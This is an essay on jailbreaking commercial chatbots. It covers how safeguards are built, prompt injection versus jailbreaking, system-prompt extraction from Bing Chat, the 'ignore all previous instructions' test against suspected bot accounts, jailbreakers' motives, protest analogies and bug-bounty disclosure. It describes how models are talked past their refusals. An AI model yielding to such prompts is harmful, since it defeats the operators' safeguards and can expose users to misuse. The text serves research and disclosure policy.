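# Jailbreaking commercial chatbots: protest, safety research or misuse, and who bears the legal risk

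## What a jailbreak is, and what détournement meant

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI chatbot to do something its safeguards are meant to prevent. Commercial chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude run on large language models, programs that write by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. The companies train these models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with a crime, and users started trying to get around the refusals almost at once. Less than a week after ChatGPT came out, the programmer Simon Willison (2022) described a contest in *A new AI game*. The player asks the chatbot for ideas for crimes, gets a refusal and has to persuade it to answer.

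Willison called this a game. Other people who jailbreak chatbots in public call it protest or safety testing, while some companies, lawyers and officials call it misuse or hacking. The dispute draws on the vocabulary of computer security and on that of a small circle of artists and writers in 1950s Paris, who used the word *détournement* to mean turning existing images, texts or products against their original meaning.

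### The parts of a deployed assistant

A deployed assistant (a chatbot that a company offers to the public) contains more than a model. Products differ in detail, but turning a message into a reply typically involves five things.

The terms of use apply before a user sends any message. They set out what the company forbids but don't block anything, and the company enforces them afterwards by acting against the user. In *Sidestepping ChatGPT’s guardrails ‘like a video game’ for jailbreak enthusiasts*, Rachel Metz (2023) reported that OpenAI's position at the time was to encourage people to push the limits of its models and to learn from what they did, but to warn or suspend users who kept prompting for forbidden output, and possibly ban them.

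An input filter checks each message before it reaches the model and blocks prompts that match known jailbreaks. TDWI's *What is jailbreaking* (2026) notes that this becomes an arms race, because people who want to get past the filter find new wordings.

If the message passes, the software joins it to the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model, which users do not normally see. A shop's system prompt might name the assistant and limit it to questions about the shop's goods. The model receives the system prompt and the message as one run of text, with markers showing who each part came from, but the markers are less reliable than they look. Willison (2026) describes experiments by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell in which the style of a passage affected how the model treated it more than the marker around it did. When the researchers reworded their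 attack texts to keep the meaning but remove the style, the average success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

OpenAI tuned the first ChatGPT on conversations that its researchers had written and on human judgements of its replies, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. This training produced a tendency to decline certain requests rather than a list of banned topics that the program looks up, which is why Willison suspected in 2022 that no company could close every way round the trained refusals.

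Last, an output filter examines the reply. Anthropic's version, Constitutional Classifiers, uses separate programs trained on a written statement of permitted and restricted content. They score the reply at every token (a word or part of a word) and can cut it off partway. According to TDWI, output filters handle unfamiliar prompts better than input filters do, but they add some delay and block some harmless replies by mistake.

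In a jailbreak, the user writes text that leads the chatbot to produce output the company did not want, without altering its code or removing its filters. This is important when lawyers ask whether a safeguard is a barrier to entering a computer or only a limit on what the computer will write.

### Phones, prompt injection and a disputed case

IBM's *AI jailbreak* traces the word to the removal of restrictions on mobile devices, particularly Apple's. iPhone owners did this to install apps of their own choosing. The comparison fits the motive better than the act. Someone who jailbreaks a phone makes a lasting change to the software on a device they own. A chatbot user neither owns nor changes the system, and the effect usually ends with the conversation, because the model works from the earlier messages in the same chat. Jenna Burrell of the research group Data & Society pointed Metz to an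 older precedent, phone phreaking, which began in the 1950s. Phreakers reproduced the network's own tones to make free calls. This is in some ways a closer match, because they also sent a system the kind of signals it was built to accept, but it is less flattering, since they took a service without paying.

Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, though many writers use the terms interchangeably. Willison coined the name in September 2022 by analogy with SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. That December he called jailbreaking "subtly different", and in March 2024 he titled a post *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*. Under his definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, prompt injection attacks an application that joins a developer's trusted prompt to untrusted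 text from elsewhere. An attack that doesn't involve this combination isn't prompt injection. Jailbreaking attacks the safety filters in the model itself.

Prompt injection and jailbreaking also tend to have different victims. *Prompt injection* (Willison, 2025) reprints a statement by Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, describing how attackers hide instructions in websites or emails to trick an AI agent, perhaps into leaking its user's private data. The victim of such an attack is the user. In a jailbreak, the user writes the prompt and gets around the company's policy. IBM nonetheless lists prompt injection as a jailbreaking technique, and some legal writers say "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaks. This confusion associates people who are typing into their own accounts with data theft.

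A single message can be both a jailbreak and a prompt injection. Almost every deployed assistant has a system prompt, so almost every message to one is untrusted text joined to trusted text. When the Stanford student Kevin Liu got Microsoft's Bing Chat to reveal its hidden instructions, his message subverted the operator's prompt, which is prompt injection by Willison's test. It was also a jailbreak, because an ordinary user got a product to do what its maker had tried to prevent.

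Nobody can identify a jailbreak from the prompt alone, as a dispute in June 2026 shows. On June 12 the United States government ordered Anthropic to suspend access by foreign nationals to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic believed the reason was a jailbreak of Fable 5. Katie Moussouris, the head of the firm Luta Security, read the report behind the order. In her account, which Willison quotes, testers gave the model flawed code. It refused to review the code for security problems but complied when they asked it to fix the code, and they took further manual steps to turn the result into scripts that tested the repairs. Moussouris denied that this bypassed anything, because such a model is meant to repair code. Anthropic called it a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of forbidden requests. The testers got round the safeguard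 if its purpose was to stop the model from locating flaws, but not if its purpose was only to stop attacks.

### Why jailbreaks borrow the product's own manners

Many jailbreaks look like ordinary requests for help, invitations to play a character, or harmless instructions. *Jailbroken*, a 2023 paper, gives the most widely cited explanation of why they work, which has two parts. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to be helpful and follow instructions, and also to be safe, and these aims can conflict. Training penalises the model for refusing harmless instructions, so it tends to follow an instruction that looks harmless even when doing so produces output the developer did not intend. The second is mismatched generalisation. Safety training covers a much smaller range of text than a model's initial training, so the model can respond to some requests that its safety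 training did not cover.

This remains a hypothesis. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls it prominent but says the specific reasons for particular failures are still not well understood. If the hypothesis is right, a developer cannot simply remove the weakness, because jailbreakers exploit the same readiness to play a part that gives a novelist a convincing villain. Moussouris made a similar argument about code, saying that nobody could remove the disputed capability without making the model worse at fixing bugs.

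A jailbreaker often uses the chatbot's politeness and obedience for a purpose the company did not choose. This reuse, more than any shared politics, invites the comparison with détournement.

### Détournement, culture jamming and recuperation

Guy Debord and Gil J Wolman set out the practice in *A User's Guide to Détournement*, which a Belgian surrealist journal printed in May 1956. The word is now associated with the Situationist International, a revolutionary group founded a year later. Ken Knabb, whose English translation appears on the Bureau of Public Secrets, an online archive of Situationist texts, kept the French noun, as most English-speaking practitioners had. He found the occasional translation "diversion" confusing because that word more commonly means idle entertainment. The meanings he lists for détournement include diversion and rerouting, but also "misuse, misappropriation,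 hijacking". Companies use the same vocabulary against jailbreakers, some of whom might describe their own work as détournement.

Debord and Wolman held that anyone may take elements from anywhere to make something new, and they classified détournement by whether the borrowed element was already important. In *minor* détournement, an unimportant element, such as a press clipping or a commonplace photograph, draws all its meaning from the new setting. In *deceptive* détournement, the new setting changes the scope of an element that already matters, such as a slogan of the French revolutionary Saint-Just or a sequence from an Eisenstein film. They proposed, for example, showing *Birth of a Nation*, D. W. Griffith's racist but technically important film, uncut but with a new soundtrack denouncing the Ku Klux Klan.

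They also stated four laws. The first is that the most distant borrowed element contributes most to the effect. In a collage about the Spanish Civil War, for example, the most revolutionary phrase came from a lipstick advertisement. The second is that alterations should be as simple as possible, because the effect depends on the audience half remembering the original. The third is that détournement becomes less effective the closer it gets to a reasoned reply. The fourth is that plain reversal is the most direct form but the least effective. Their example was the Black Mass, which preserves Christian ritual by inverting it. A later Situationist text in the same Bureau of Public Secrets archive attributes the method's power to double meaning, because the old and new senses are present together.

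Debord and Wolman's laws are stricter than the modern use of the word. A well-known assistant's voice is already significant, so a jailbreak that redirects it would be what they called deceptive détournement. But a jailbreak that nobody else reads has no audience to remember the original, and one that merely makes a polite assistant abusive is a reversal, the form they ranked lowest. They also did not expect détournement to be legal. They wanted to abolish personal property in cultural material, and they praised détournement for "clashing head-on with all social and legal conventions".

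The practice acquired an American name in the 1980s. *Over The Edge Vol. 1*, an album by the San Francisco Bay Area sound-collage band Negativland, presents a mock convention of people who jam radio broadcasts, at which a character called Crosley Bendix coins the term "cultural jamming". The term is usually dated to 1984 because the programme is titled *JamCon '84*, although the band dates the release to 1985. The critic Mark Dery made the term widely known in his 1993 essay *Culture Jamming*, which named Situationist détournement among its forerunners. His typical case is the altered billboard. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, for instance, the Billboard Liberation Front changed a few words of a radio station's advertisement so that it mocked Exxon. Dery also included outlaw computer hacking, provided it aims to expose institutional or corporate wrongdoing, and this is the closest the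 early literature comes to including jailbreakers. Afsheen Joseph Nomai (2008), in *Culture Jamming*, similarly defines the jammer as someone who borrows or mimics the language of popular culture to make something critical of the status quo, which excludes a player who wants only to win Willison's game.

Such gestures are usually absorbed by the thing they oppose, which the Situationists called *recuperation*. In a new introduction to his essay, Dery (2010) complained that advertisers had hijacked the look of culture jamming, and wondered whether culture jamming had always been a "release valve" for discontent that might otherwise have taken a more political form. Moritz Fink and Marilyn DeLaure, who edited a later book on the subject, were less gloomy. They told Henry Jenkins, in *What Do You Mean By "Culture Jamming"?*, that some advertising designers also worked on the side for activist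 groups such as Adbusters, so the boundary between advertising and activism may never have been firm.

Something similar began early with chatbots. In 2023 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, reposted a well-known jailbreaker's message and wrote that the company was considering a bounty programme or a network of red-teamers, people who attack a system to find and report its flaws. "Democratized red teaming is one reason we deploy these models," he added. A protester could fairly call this recuperation, though it is the result a safety researcher would want.

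### The parties, and three separate questions

Alex Albert, the jailbreaker whom Brockman reposted, was then a 22-year-old student at the University of Washington, and he held two overlapping roles in this dispute. He was a *user* who typed prompts into ChatGPT. He also ran Jailbreak Chat, a website where visitors shared prompts and voted on how well they worked, which made him a *publisher* of exploits, partly answerable for what strangers did with them. A *researcher* jailbreaks to learn about the system. Mark Riedl, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, told Metz that he had used a jailbreak to get a basketball forecast, a query that could have exposed bias.

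The company that makes a model is its *developer*, and the company that offers it to users in a product is the *deployer*. OpenAI is both for ChatGPT. When Microsoft put OpenAI's GPT-4 into its Copilot assistant, OpenAI was the developer and Microsoft the deployer. If a safeguard fails in such a product, either company might be at fault.

Arguments among these parties tend to confuse what kind of act a jailbreak is with whether it is lawful and whether it is justified. *Aesthetic Disobedience*, by the philosopher Jonathan Neufeld, helps separate these questions. It describes civil disobedience as breaking a law to draw public attention to a conflict between the legal system and a community's shared commitments, and to recommend reform. Aesthetic disobedience does the same with an entrenched norm of the art world. Both descriptions concern which rule someone breaks and why, and an act can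 fit either one and still be wrong, since people can disobey for a bad cause. Calling a jailbreak civil disobedience also concedes that it breaks a law, which a jailbreaker who has broken only a company's rules has no reason to concede.

Whether a jailbreak is lawful depends on contracts and on statutes such as the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main United States federal law against hacking, and a court may rule against a sincere protester or in favour of a vandal. Whether it is justified depends on such things as the harm risked, who bears it and whether a milder course was open. A single word can prejudge both questions. IBM defines AI jailbreaks as the work of "hackers" who exploit vulnerabilities, then recommends that security professionals simulate the same attacks as ethical hacking. The prompts may be identical, but the professionals have the system owner's permission, which bears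 on whether the act is lawful, and a different purpose, which bears on whether it is justified.

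## The case that jailbreaking is protest

The case for calling a jailbreak a protest starts from the fact that a deployed assistant speaks to the public in a company's name, often where an employee used to. The company chooses its persona, its tone and the subjects it declines, and the people who have to talk to it have no say. Over time, they may stop noticing that anyone made these choices and assume that such machines are just naturally cheerful and polite when they refuse. On this view, a user who makes the assistant break character, using only the chat the company provides, is criticizing the product. The assistant's replies show anyone who reads the exchange that the company chose the character and could have chosen a different one.

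Much of that is easy to grant, but breaking a chatbot's character may not expose a choice the company made. Some refusals are accidents of training that nobody at the company decided on. A user who asks for an insulting poem and gets one has learned mainly that the model writes what people ask for, and little about the company. A user can also expose a choice without objecting to it. The argument therefore has to be judged case by case, and it is strongest where readers can tell from the published exchange what the complaint is.

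### The talking dolls of 1993

The closest precedent is Teen Talk Barbie, which the toy company Mattel released in 1992. According to Sidney Kolpas of Delaware County Community College, Mattel created a library of 270 phrases and gave each doll four of them at random. One was "Math class is tough", which angered mathematicians and teachers. Mattel withdrew that phrase but kept the ones about clothes, shopping and weddings.

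The next year a group of performance artists in New York's East Village, calling themselves the Barbie Liberation Organization, began buying Teen Talk Barbies and Hasbro's talking G.I. Joe soldiers at $40 to $50 each. Firestone reported in *Barbie Liberation Organization* (1993) that they swapped the dolls' voice boxes and, with some helpers, put the dolls back on shop shelves in at least two states. Children who received them heard G.I. Joe talk about wanting to go shopping, or Barbie shout "Vengeance is mine!" Each doll came with a leaflet that listed phone numbers for the group and for local newspapers and television stations, and urged buyers who agreed with the group to call the press.

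The Barbie Liberation Organization claimed to have altered 300 dolls, but Firestone found confirmation of only about a dozen, in Albany, San Diego and Walnut Creek, California. The group claims on its website that it left both manufacturers in disarray. A Hasbro vice president told Firestone at the time that the company had had a good chuckle, and he doubted that the prank would dent sales. The best evidence that the message got through is the reaction of one child, seven-year-old Zachariah Zelin, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Joe Doesn't Sound Himself These Days*. He refused to give back a soldier with Barbie's voice because "He's teaching me not to fight." Joanne Oppenheim, who reviewed children's toys and opposed war toys herself, told Firestone that the prank was a cheap shot and unfair to the kids.

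The swap closely resembles a jailbreak because the artists wrote no new lines. A company had recorded every phrase for children to hear, and adults noticed how odd the phrases were once they came out of the wrong doll. The comparison is weaker on authorship. The manufacturer wrote everything a doll said, whereas a chatbot composes its reply in response to a request, so a company can fairly answer that the user partly wrote the reply. The chatbot user is easier to defend when it comes to who is subjected to the joke. The artists tried theirs on children who had asked for something else, while someone who gets a chatbot to insult the company that owns it normally surprises only that company.

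### DPD's poem and the Sora leak

In January 2024 Ashley Beauchamp, a pianist and conductor in London, tried to find a missing parcel through the delivery firm DPD's chat service. The bot couldn't trace it, pass him to a person or give him a phone number. He got so frustrated that he tried to find out what it "actually could do", he told Sky News in remarks reprinted in Barrhead News' *DPD AI chatbot swears at customer trying to locate missing parcel*. He asked for a joke, then for a poem about bad chatbot service, and he encouraged it to swear. It did all three. Cyprus Mail's *UK parcel firm disables AI after poetic bot goes rogue* (2024) quotes the poem, which begins with a useless chatbot named DPD and ends with everyone rejoicing at its closure because they can now get help from a real person. Beauchamp's post on X drew 1.1 million views in about two days. DPD blamed an error after a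 system update and switched off the AI part of the service.

It is doubtful that this was a jailbreak. Beauchamp needed only a few prompts, and if DPD's explanation is right, the update may have removed the safeguards he would otherwise have had to bypass. The case for calling it a protest is stronger. He asked for the poem, so its criticism of DPD is his own. But he did not create the contrast that made the exchange worth reading, between the bot's inability to supply a phone number and its ability to write verse on demand. He also stated his complaint directly in the post, which Fortune (2024) reproduced, writing that DPD had replaced its customer service chat with a robot that was "utterly useless at answering any queries".

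The artists who leaked access to Sora, OpenAI's unreleased video generator, were plainly protesting, but they didn't jailbreak anything. OpenAI had offered early access to about 300 artists. On November 26, 2024, a group of them published a working connection to Sora on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, with an open letter to "corporate AI overlords". Elwes (2024), who signed the letter, reports in *Art in the Cage of Digital Reproduction* that users made 217 videos before OpenAI cut the connection three hours later. The artists objected that hundreds of people were testing the product unpaid for a company valued at $150 billion, and that OpenAI had to approve every output before they could share it. They didn't oppose AI as a tool for art, and they recommended several open-source video generators. Elwes also asks why artists should respect OpenAI's intellectual property if OpenAI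 doesn't treat theirs as off limits.

OpenAI rejected the accusation. A spokesperson told Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI’s Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists*, that participation was voluntary, that artists did not have to give feedback or use the tool, and that the company would keep supporting them through grants and events. OpenAI did require them to use the tool responsibly and not share confidential details, according to The Decoder's *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (2024). The leakers presumably broke that condition. Goldman notes that they shared only access to the model, not its code or weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), so OpenAI could end the leak by closing the connection.

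The testers shared access they already had and did not use prompts to get around Sora's restrictions. The case still belongs here because, unlike most jailbreakers, many of the artists signed a statement of the changes they wanted, and they gave up their own access and any hope of another invitation to make it.

### Unmasking suspected bots

In *Ignore All Previous Instructions*, Day, Jezierska and Woodgate (2026) extend the idea from companies' assistants to propaganda accounts. They argue that when many accounts repeat a hostile claim, readers infer that many people believe it, and that language models let one operator produce that volume of posts cheaply. A reader who suspects that an account is automated can reply by telling it to drop its task and do something harmless and absurd, such as provide a cupcake recipe. If it does, everyone following the thread can see that the apparent believer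 was a program, without anyone deleting a post or silencing a speaker. If the account belongs to a person, the reply merely puzzles them, which Day and colleagues consider harmless. They call the practice an emergent form of civil peace building.

Their evidence is one Reddit screenshot, which they label unverified. It shows an account with a Russian flag as its picture going from arguing about the war in Ukraine to supplying the recipe. They collected no data from users and leave it to future research to test whether the method is effective or changes public opinion. They also concede that a bot may resist the instruction and so pass as human, which would make the test most misleading against the most capable operators. Conversely, a person might well answer with a recipe as a joke and be mistaken for a bot.

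This is prompt injection by Willison's definition, because the message subverts an operator's instructions. The target also differs from DPD's chatbot. The operator of a propaganda account needs readers to believe that a person is writing, so exposing the bot defeats the account's purpose. DPD never hid that its bot was a bot, so making it break character reveals less, and someone protesting against an ordinary assistant has to find something else to reveal.

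### What jailbreakers say they want

Judging by the available interviews, few jailbreakers seem to be protesting. The fullest evidence is in *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), for which Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT came out. They began with the people who posted most in online discussions of jailbreaking, asked each of them to suggest others, and stopped when new interviews were adding little. Some participants worked at Microsoft or Google, and one did inventory at a cannabis farm. The sample is heavily male, partly because only four of the twelve practitioners who were not men agreed to an interview.

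*Summon a demon and bind it* mostly avoids exact counts because it maps the range of motives rather than measuring how common each one was. It uses "most" for more than 14 people, "many" for 7 to 13 and "some" for 4 to 6. Most participants attacked the models simply for fun. Many were also worried about harm, and many mentioned the social credit that a good post brings. For some, exploring a model's limits was part of making art. One wanted somebody to hire him to do it, an answer he called banal.

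When the researchers first labelled the transcripts, none of their labels for motivation named protest. They left "censorship" and "corporate motivations" uncategorised. The participant closest to a protester objected to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, acting as though he could keep ever more powerful AI under control, and wanted people to understand that such systems "break down immediately" against a clever opponent. This is a public accusation against a named company, with the jailbreak as evidence, but it is about safety, not the persona or the refusals.

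These interviews can't show how common any motive is. The sample was limited to people who shared their work openly and agreed to talk about it, in the first weeks of a new hobby. The researchers also included lack of malice in their definition of the activity.

A later survey, *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), covers more people in less depth. Of the chatbot users surveyed, 14.2% had jailbroken a chatbot to explore its abilities and boundaries, 13.4% for entertainment and 13.2% to get specific information, with some giving more than one reason. Women made up 42.2% of the users but 26% of the jailbreakers, so the male skew in the interviews was probably not due only to who agreed to talk. Protest is not among the motives the survey reports, so its frequency is unknown, and some of the users who were exploring boundaries may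 also have objected to them.

Alex Albert, the student who ran Jailbreak Chat, is probably more typical than the Sora artists. He told Metz that a successful jailbreak felt like unlocking the next level of a video game. Jenna Burrell of Data & Society suggested to Metz that jailbreaks also give people a sense of control over a new technology. That motive is closer to protest, but a person can enjoy feeling in control without wanting the company to change anything.

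### Testing the cases against Debord and Wolman

A playful motive doesn't rule out détournement. In *A User's Guide to Détournement*, Debord and Wolman wrote that most of the détournement they saw was unconscious or accidental, and that the best examples came from advertising. They also thought that the need for passwords and secret languages was inseparable from a tendency toward play. They judged détournement by its effect on an audience that half remembered the original.

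If the screenshot is genuine, the unmasked bot is the best fit for their laws about distant elements and reasoned replies. Because a cupcake recipe has nothing to do with the war in Ukraine, it shows that the account is not a sincere partisan, whereas a careful rebuttal would only have continued the argument.

The dolls do well on simplicity, since the artists changed one component and every buyer knew how a soldier should talk. But the swap is a reversal, the form Debord and Wolman ranked lowest, and it preserves the values it inverts. A soldier who loves shopping is funny only to people who think shopping is for girls. Debord and Wolman allowed that a reversal may have "a certain progressive aspect", and the boy in San Diego is some support for that.

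DPD's poem is also a reversal, since the firm's own chatbot produced an attack on the firm. It still carries a message about the medium, because an automated customer service system generated the complaint about automated customer service. The swearing adds nothing. Debord and Wolman dismissed scandal for its own sake, and they found Duchamp's moustache on the Mona Lisa no more interesting than the painting without it. Making a chatbot swear is much the same joke. They might have criticized the poem too, since they distrusted parody that takes for granted the situation it mocks, and most people who shared the exchange presumably already expected chat services to be bad.

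The Sora leak is not strictly détournement, because the artists gave the tool away without changing what it meant. The remaining candidates, puzzles such as Albert's and the games that Inie's participants described, are not addressed to anyone. In the games, the player tries to get the model to suggest crimes or explain how to raise the dead.

Keturakis (2026), in *The intersection of artificial stupidity, creativity and ethics*, offers a way to defend even pointless jailbreaks. He treats jailbreaking as "artificial stupidity", which means using a device while pretending not to know what it is for. One of his comparisons is the London-based artist Micheál O'Connell, who goes through a shop's automatic checkout without buying anything and leaves with a receipt to prove it. On this view, a user who acts stupid refuses to be the predictable customer the system was built for, and a pointless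 jailbreak is a small act of resistance because it is pointless. Keturakis himself got ChatGPT to describe a virus that would make mice turn people into pencils.

This is an attractive account of what such an act could mean, but it isn't evidence of what jailbreakers intend. Keturakis closely read prompts that he chose as typical from two public collections, and he describes the largest group of jailbreak users as people who enjoy going against the default settings. He also warns that jailbreaking is unregulated and can do a lot of harm. He calls jailbreak prompts empty signifiers because they only prepare the model and leave the user to decide what to ask, which counts against the protest reading. A satirist and a criminal can use the same prompt copied from a website equally well, so any protest has to lie in what the user then requests and publishes.

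Keturakis observes that many jailbreak prompts present the model as a captive whom the user will free, yet require the freed model to obey the user under any conditions, so it falls "from one slavery to another". *Blind Compliance* (2026) goes further. It argues that the language of liberation, which people who jailbroke phones used when they spoke of reaching the true technology beneath the manufacturer's restrictions, misleads when applied to language models. It compares the dynamics of jailbreaking with those of coercive control and sexual violence, but disclaims any judgement of particular jailbreakers. The comparison depends on treating models as "relational agents", which many readers will not accept. But the liberation story is weak even without that premise, because a model that plays a rebel on request is still playing a part, and the user has only replaced the company's script with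 another. A protester can more plausibly claim to have shown that the model's voice is scripted than to have freed the model.

### Whether companies turn protest into free testing

Even a jailbreak with a clear message may end up helping the company. Jailbreakers publish what they find, and the company reads it and closes the gap. Inie and colleagues saw this happening from the start. The accounts of a few prolific jailbreakers had become a public resource, and the developers, who urgently needed testers of their own, were among the people using it. Keturakis cites reports from AI security companies suggesting that jailbreak prompts nearly doubled in length over two years as filters got better at recognising dangerous scenarios. The hobbyists' skill and the companies' defences have grown together, but only the companies' staff are paid for the work. When Greg Brockman welcomed "democratized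 red teaming", he was describing what the Situationists called recuperation. The Sora artists, whom OpenAI had brought in partly as red-teamers, made the same complaint when they said they were not its "free bug testers".

Those who see jailbreaking as protest reply that a company can block a technique more easily than it can resolve a complaint. DPD could fix its bot's behaviour, but that wouldn't have given Beauchamp a person to talk to, and people had already read the exchange. Mattel had made a small concession by dropping the line about maths while keeping the shopping, and the Barbie Liberation Organization targeted what was left. A fix can even support the protester's argument, because a company that tightens its assistant after a public embarrassment confirms that it decides what the assistant says.

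That reply does not apply to a clever prompt posted without comment, which contains only a technique. Once the company has fixed the flaw, the jailbreaker has simply done unpaid work for it. Jailbreakers who object to this can ask for payment, which some companies offer as bounties, or stop doing the work. The Sora artists stopped, and they could do so publicly because they had access to give up. An ordinary user who keeps a jailbreak secret from the company also keeps it from the public, so nobody knows about the protest.

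## The case that jailbreaking is safety research

People who defend jailbreaking as safety research treat a jailbreak as a test result showing that a safeguard fails, ideally obtained before someone with worse intentions finds the same gap. They argue that outsiders have to look for flaws because developers can't find every flaw in their own products and have reasons to play down those they do find. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot for this purpose has good reason to tell the company.

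A chatbot accepts any text, in any language, from hundreds of millions of people, and no company can test more than a small fraction of the possible inputs before release. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists flaws that independent researchers found after release. Some appeared in languages with little training data, and others let customers remove a model's safety training through the companies' customisation services.

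Anthropic's public jailbreak challenge gives a rough idea of what a crowd can add to safety testing. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, 339 people took part in more than 300,000 chats, and Anthropic paid four teams a total of $55,000. One of those teams passed all eight levels with a universal jailbreak. The defence did well, since so few people succeeded, but a small group of hired testers might easily have missed what that team found.

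The argument about motive is harder to prove. A company that advertises how well its model resists attack weakens that claim by confirming that an attack worked. Longpre and colleagues quote a statement by the Ada Lovelace Institute and a dozen other groups that companies must not "assign and mark their own homework". This conflict of interest is a good reason not to rely on the companies' word alone, though it doesn't show that any company has hidden a flaw.

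Longpre and colleagues argue that a company that relies on outside testers it hires is choosing its own examiners. In their experience, researchers with friends at a company get in more easily, while others may never hear back about their applications. A company could say that its hired testers make public jailbreaking unnecessary, and their argument is a reason to also allow testing by people the company did not pick, though it doesn't show that every jailbreak posted online is a test.

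### From safe harbours to flaw reports

Longpre and colleagues reviewed the early-2024 policies of seven developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. The terms of service for most of the popular systems forbade jailbreaking, with no clear exception for research, and allowed the company to close an account or sue. Only Google and Inflection gave users a justification when they enforced their rules, and the reviewers found an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. Some companies promised not to sue researchers, but the promises mostly covered conventional security work, such as finding a way into other people's accounts.

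The reviewers knew of researchers whose accounts OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection or Midjourney had suspended, but withheld most details to protect the people concerned. They give the example of Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the paper, whom Midjourney repeatedly suspended after he found that its image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". Replacing the accounts soon cost hundreds of dollars. They report that other researchers picked milder subjects to avoid trouble, or told only a few close contacts what they had found.

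Much of this comes from informal conversations among the authors and their colleagues. They admit that their sample leaves out anyone who was deterred from the work altogether, and say that OpenAI often enforced its rules laxly. The paper is therefore better evidence of researchers' worry than of how much research that worry prevented.

Longpre and colleagues, and an open letter that accompanied the paper, asked companies to promise not to sue good-faith researchers and not to suspend their accounts. Companies could keep the second promise by letting universities or non-profits vet researchers in advance, or by offering a fair appeal afterwards. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, respect other people's privacy, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. OpenAI extended its own promise to academic research on model safety after reading an early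 draft, which suggests that the request was not outlandish.

In 2025 a group of 34 authors, again including Longpre, proposed a system for reporting flaws, which Longpre and Appel summarise in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. A researcher would fill in a standard report giving the system, the time, the steps to reproduce the problem and the policy it violates. If the flaw is in the model's output, the report should also include how often the bad output appears. A new coordination centre would send the report to every affected company, because similar models often share flaws, and would publish it after a delay. Longpre told Myers that the proposal "can't just be a framework on paper", and that companies would have to change their policies.

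### Where a researcher can take a jailbreak in 2026

Some policies did change, and in August 2024 Anthropic began testing payments for universal jailbreaks. Axios reported at the time, in *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024), that no technology company had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in chatbot outputs. A year later such payments were still rare. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities of any kind. Eleven mentioned jailbreaks in their policies, and only three of those accepted them as eligible findings.

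*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) is the fullest recent account of the reporting channels. Rich Barton-Cooper, who has found universal jailbreaks himself, is a research manager at MATS Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety. Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, another non-profit, which tests models for developers, including OpenAI, before release. Both know first-hand how companies treat reports, but they also have a stake in how much companies value outside testing and would benefit from the changes they want.

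The table sets out the main routes for someone who has found a jailbreak. In every case the developer judges the finding itself.

| Route | Who can use it | What it covers | Top reward | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Bio Bounty Program | Applicants OpenAI accepts | Universal jailbreaks for biological risks | $50,000 | Non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic, private programme | Applicants and invited researchers | Universal jailbreaks for biological risks | $35,000 | Non-disclosure agreement |
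| Anthropic, cyber channel | Anyone | Cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | None | Publication once timing is agreed |
| Anthropic, email | Anyone | Jailbreaks and other safety problems | None stated | Enough detail to replicate the problem |
| Google, tools in its products | Any user | Unsafe or unlawful responses | None | No promise of action |
| SpaceXSI, email | Anyone | Jailbreaks and other model problems | None stated | Outside the paid bounty |

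The programmes with the largest rewards also have the strictest secrecy rules. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) doubled its reward for a universal jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000 and made its temporary programme permanent. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience. Those OpenAI accepts sign a non-disclosure agreement and try to get the model to answer a fixed set of biosafety questions. Anthropic's programme is similar. Anthropic (2025) offered up to $25,000 in a round that ended after a few days, then moved the participants to a new programme. According to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a critique posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, the current maximum is $35,000 and Anthropic accepts only people with relevant experience.

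According to the terms quoted by Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic forbids participants to disclose jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", outside the programme without its consent, and OpenAI's confidentiality agreement covers every prompt, output, finding and message. Secrecy makes sense while a jailbreak still works, because someone could use it to get help with a weapon. Secrecy is much harder to justify after the fix, at least for a general account that leaves out the prompt and the model's answers. The agreements also don't make clear whether a researcher may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness.

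Anthropic's channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks is far more open, though Anthropic doesn't pay for findings. The company launched it on HackerOne, a platform for reporting flaws, when it restored access to Fable 5 after the government's suspension order, and published a draft severity scale at the same time. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit a finding without a non-disclosure agreement, publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other companies.

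Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains the difference between the two programmes. They argue that after the suspension Anthropic badly needed to show it had a credible process for cyber jailbreaks, and that no comparable crisis had forced it to act on biology. That is plausible, but there may also be a principled reason. Anthropic notes that security specialists have long considered responsible publication a net benefit, because defenders learn what to repair. A company can patch its software within days of a warning, but there is no similarly quick way to protect the public from a pathogen. That justifies more caution with biological findings, but not permanent silence about a jailbreak that no longer works.

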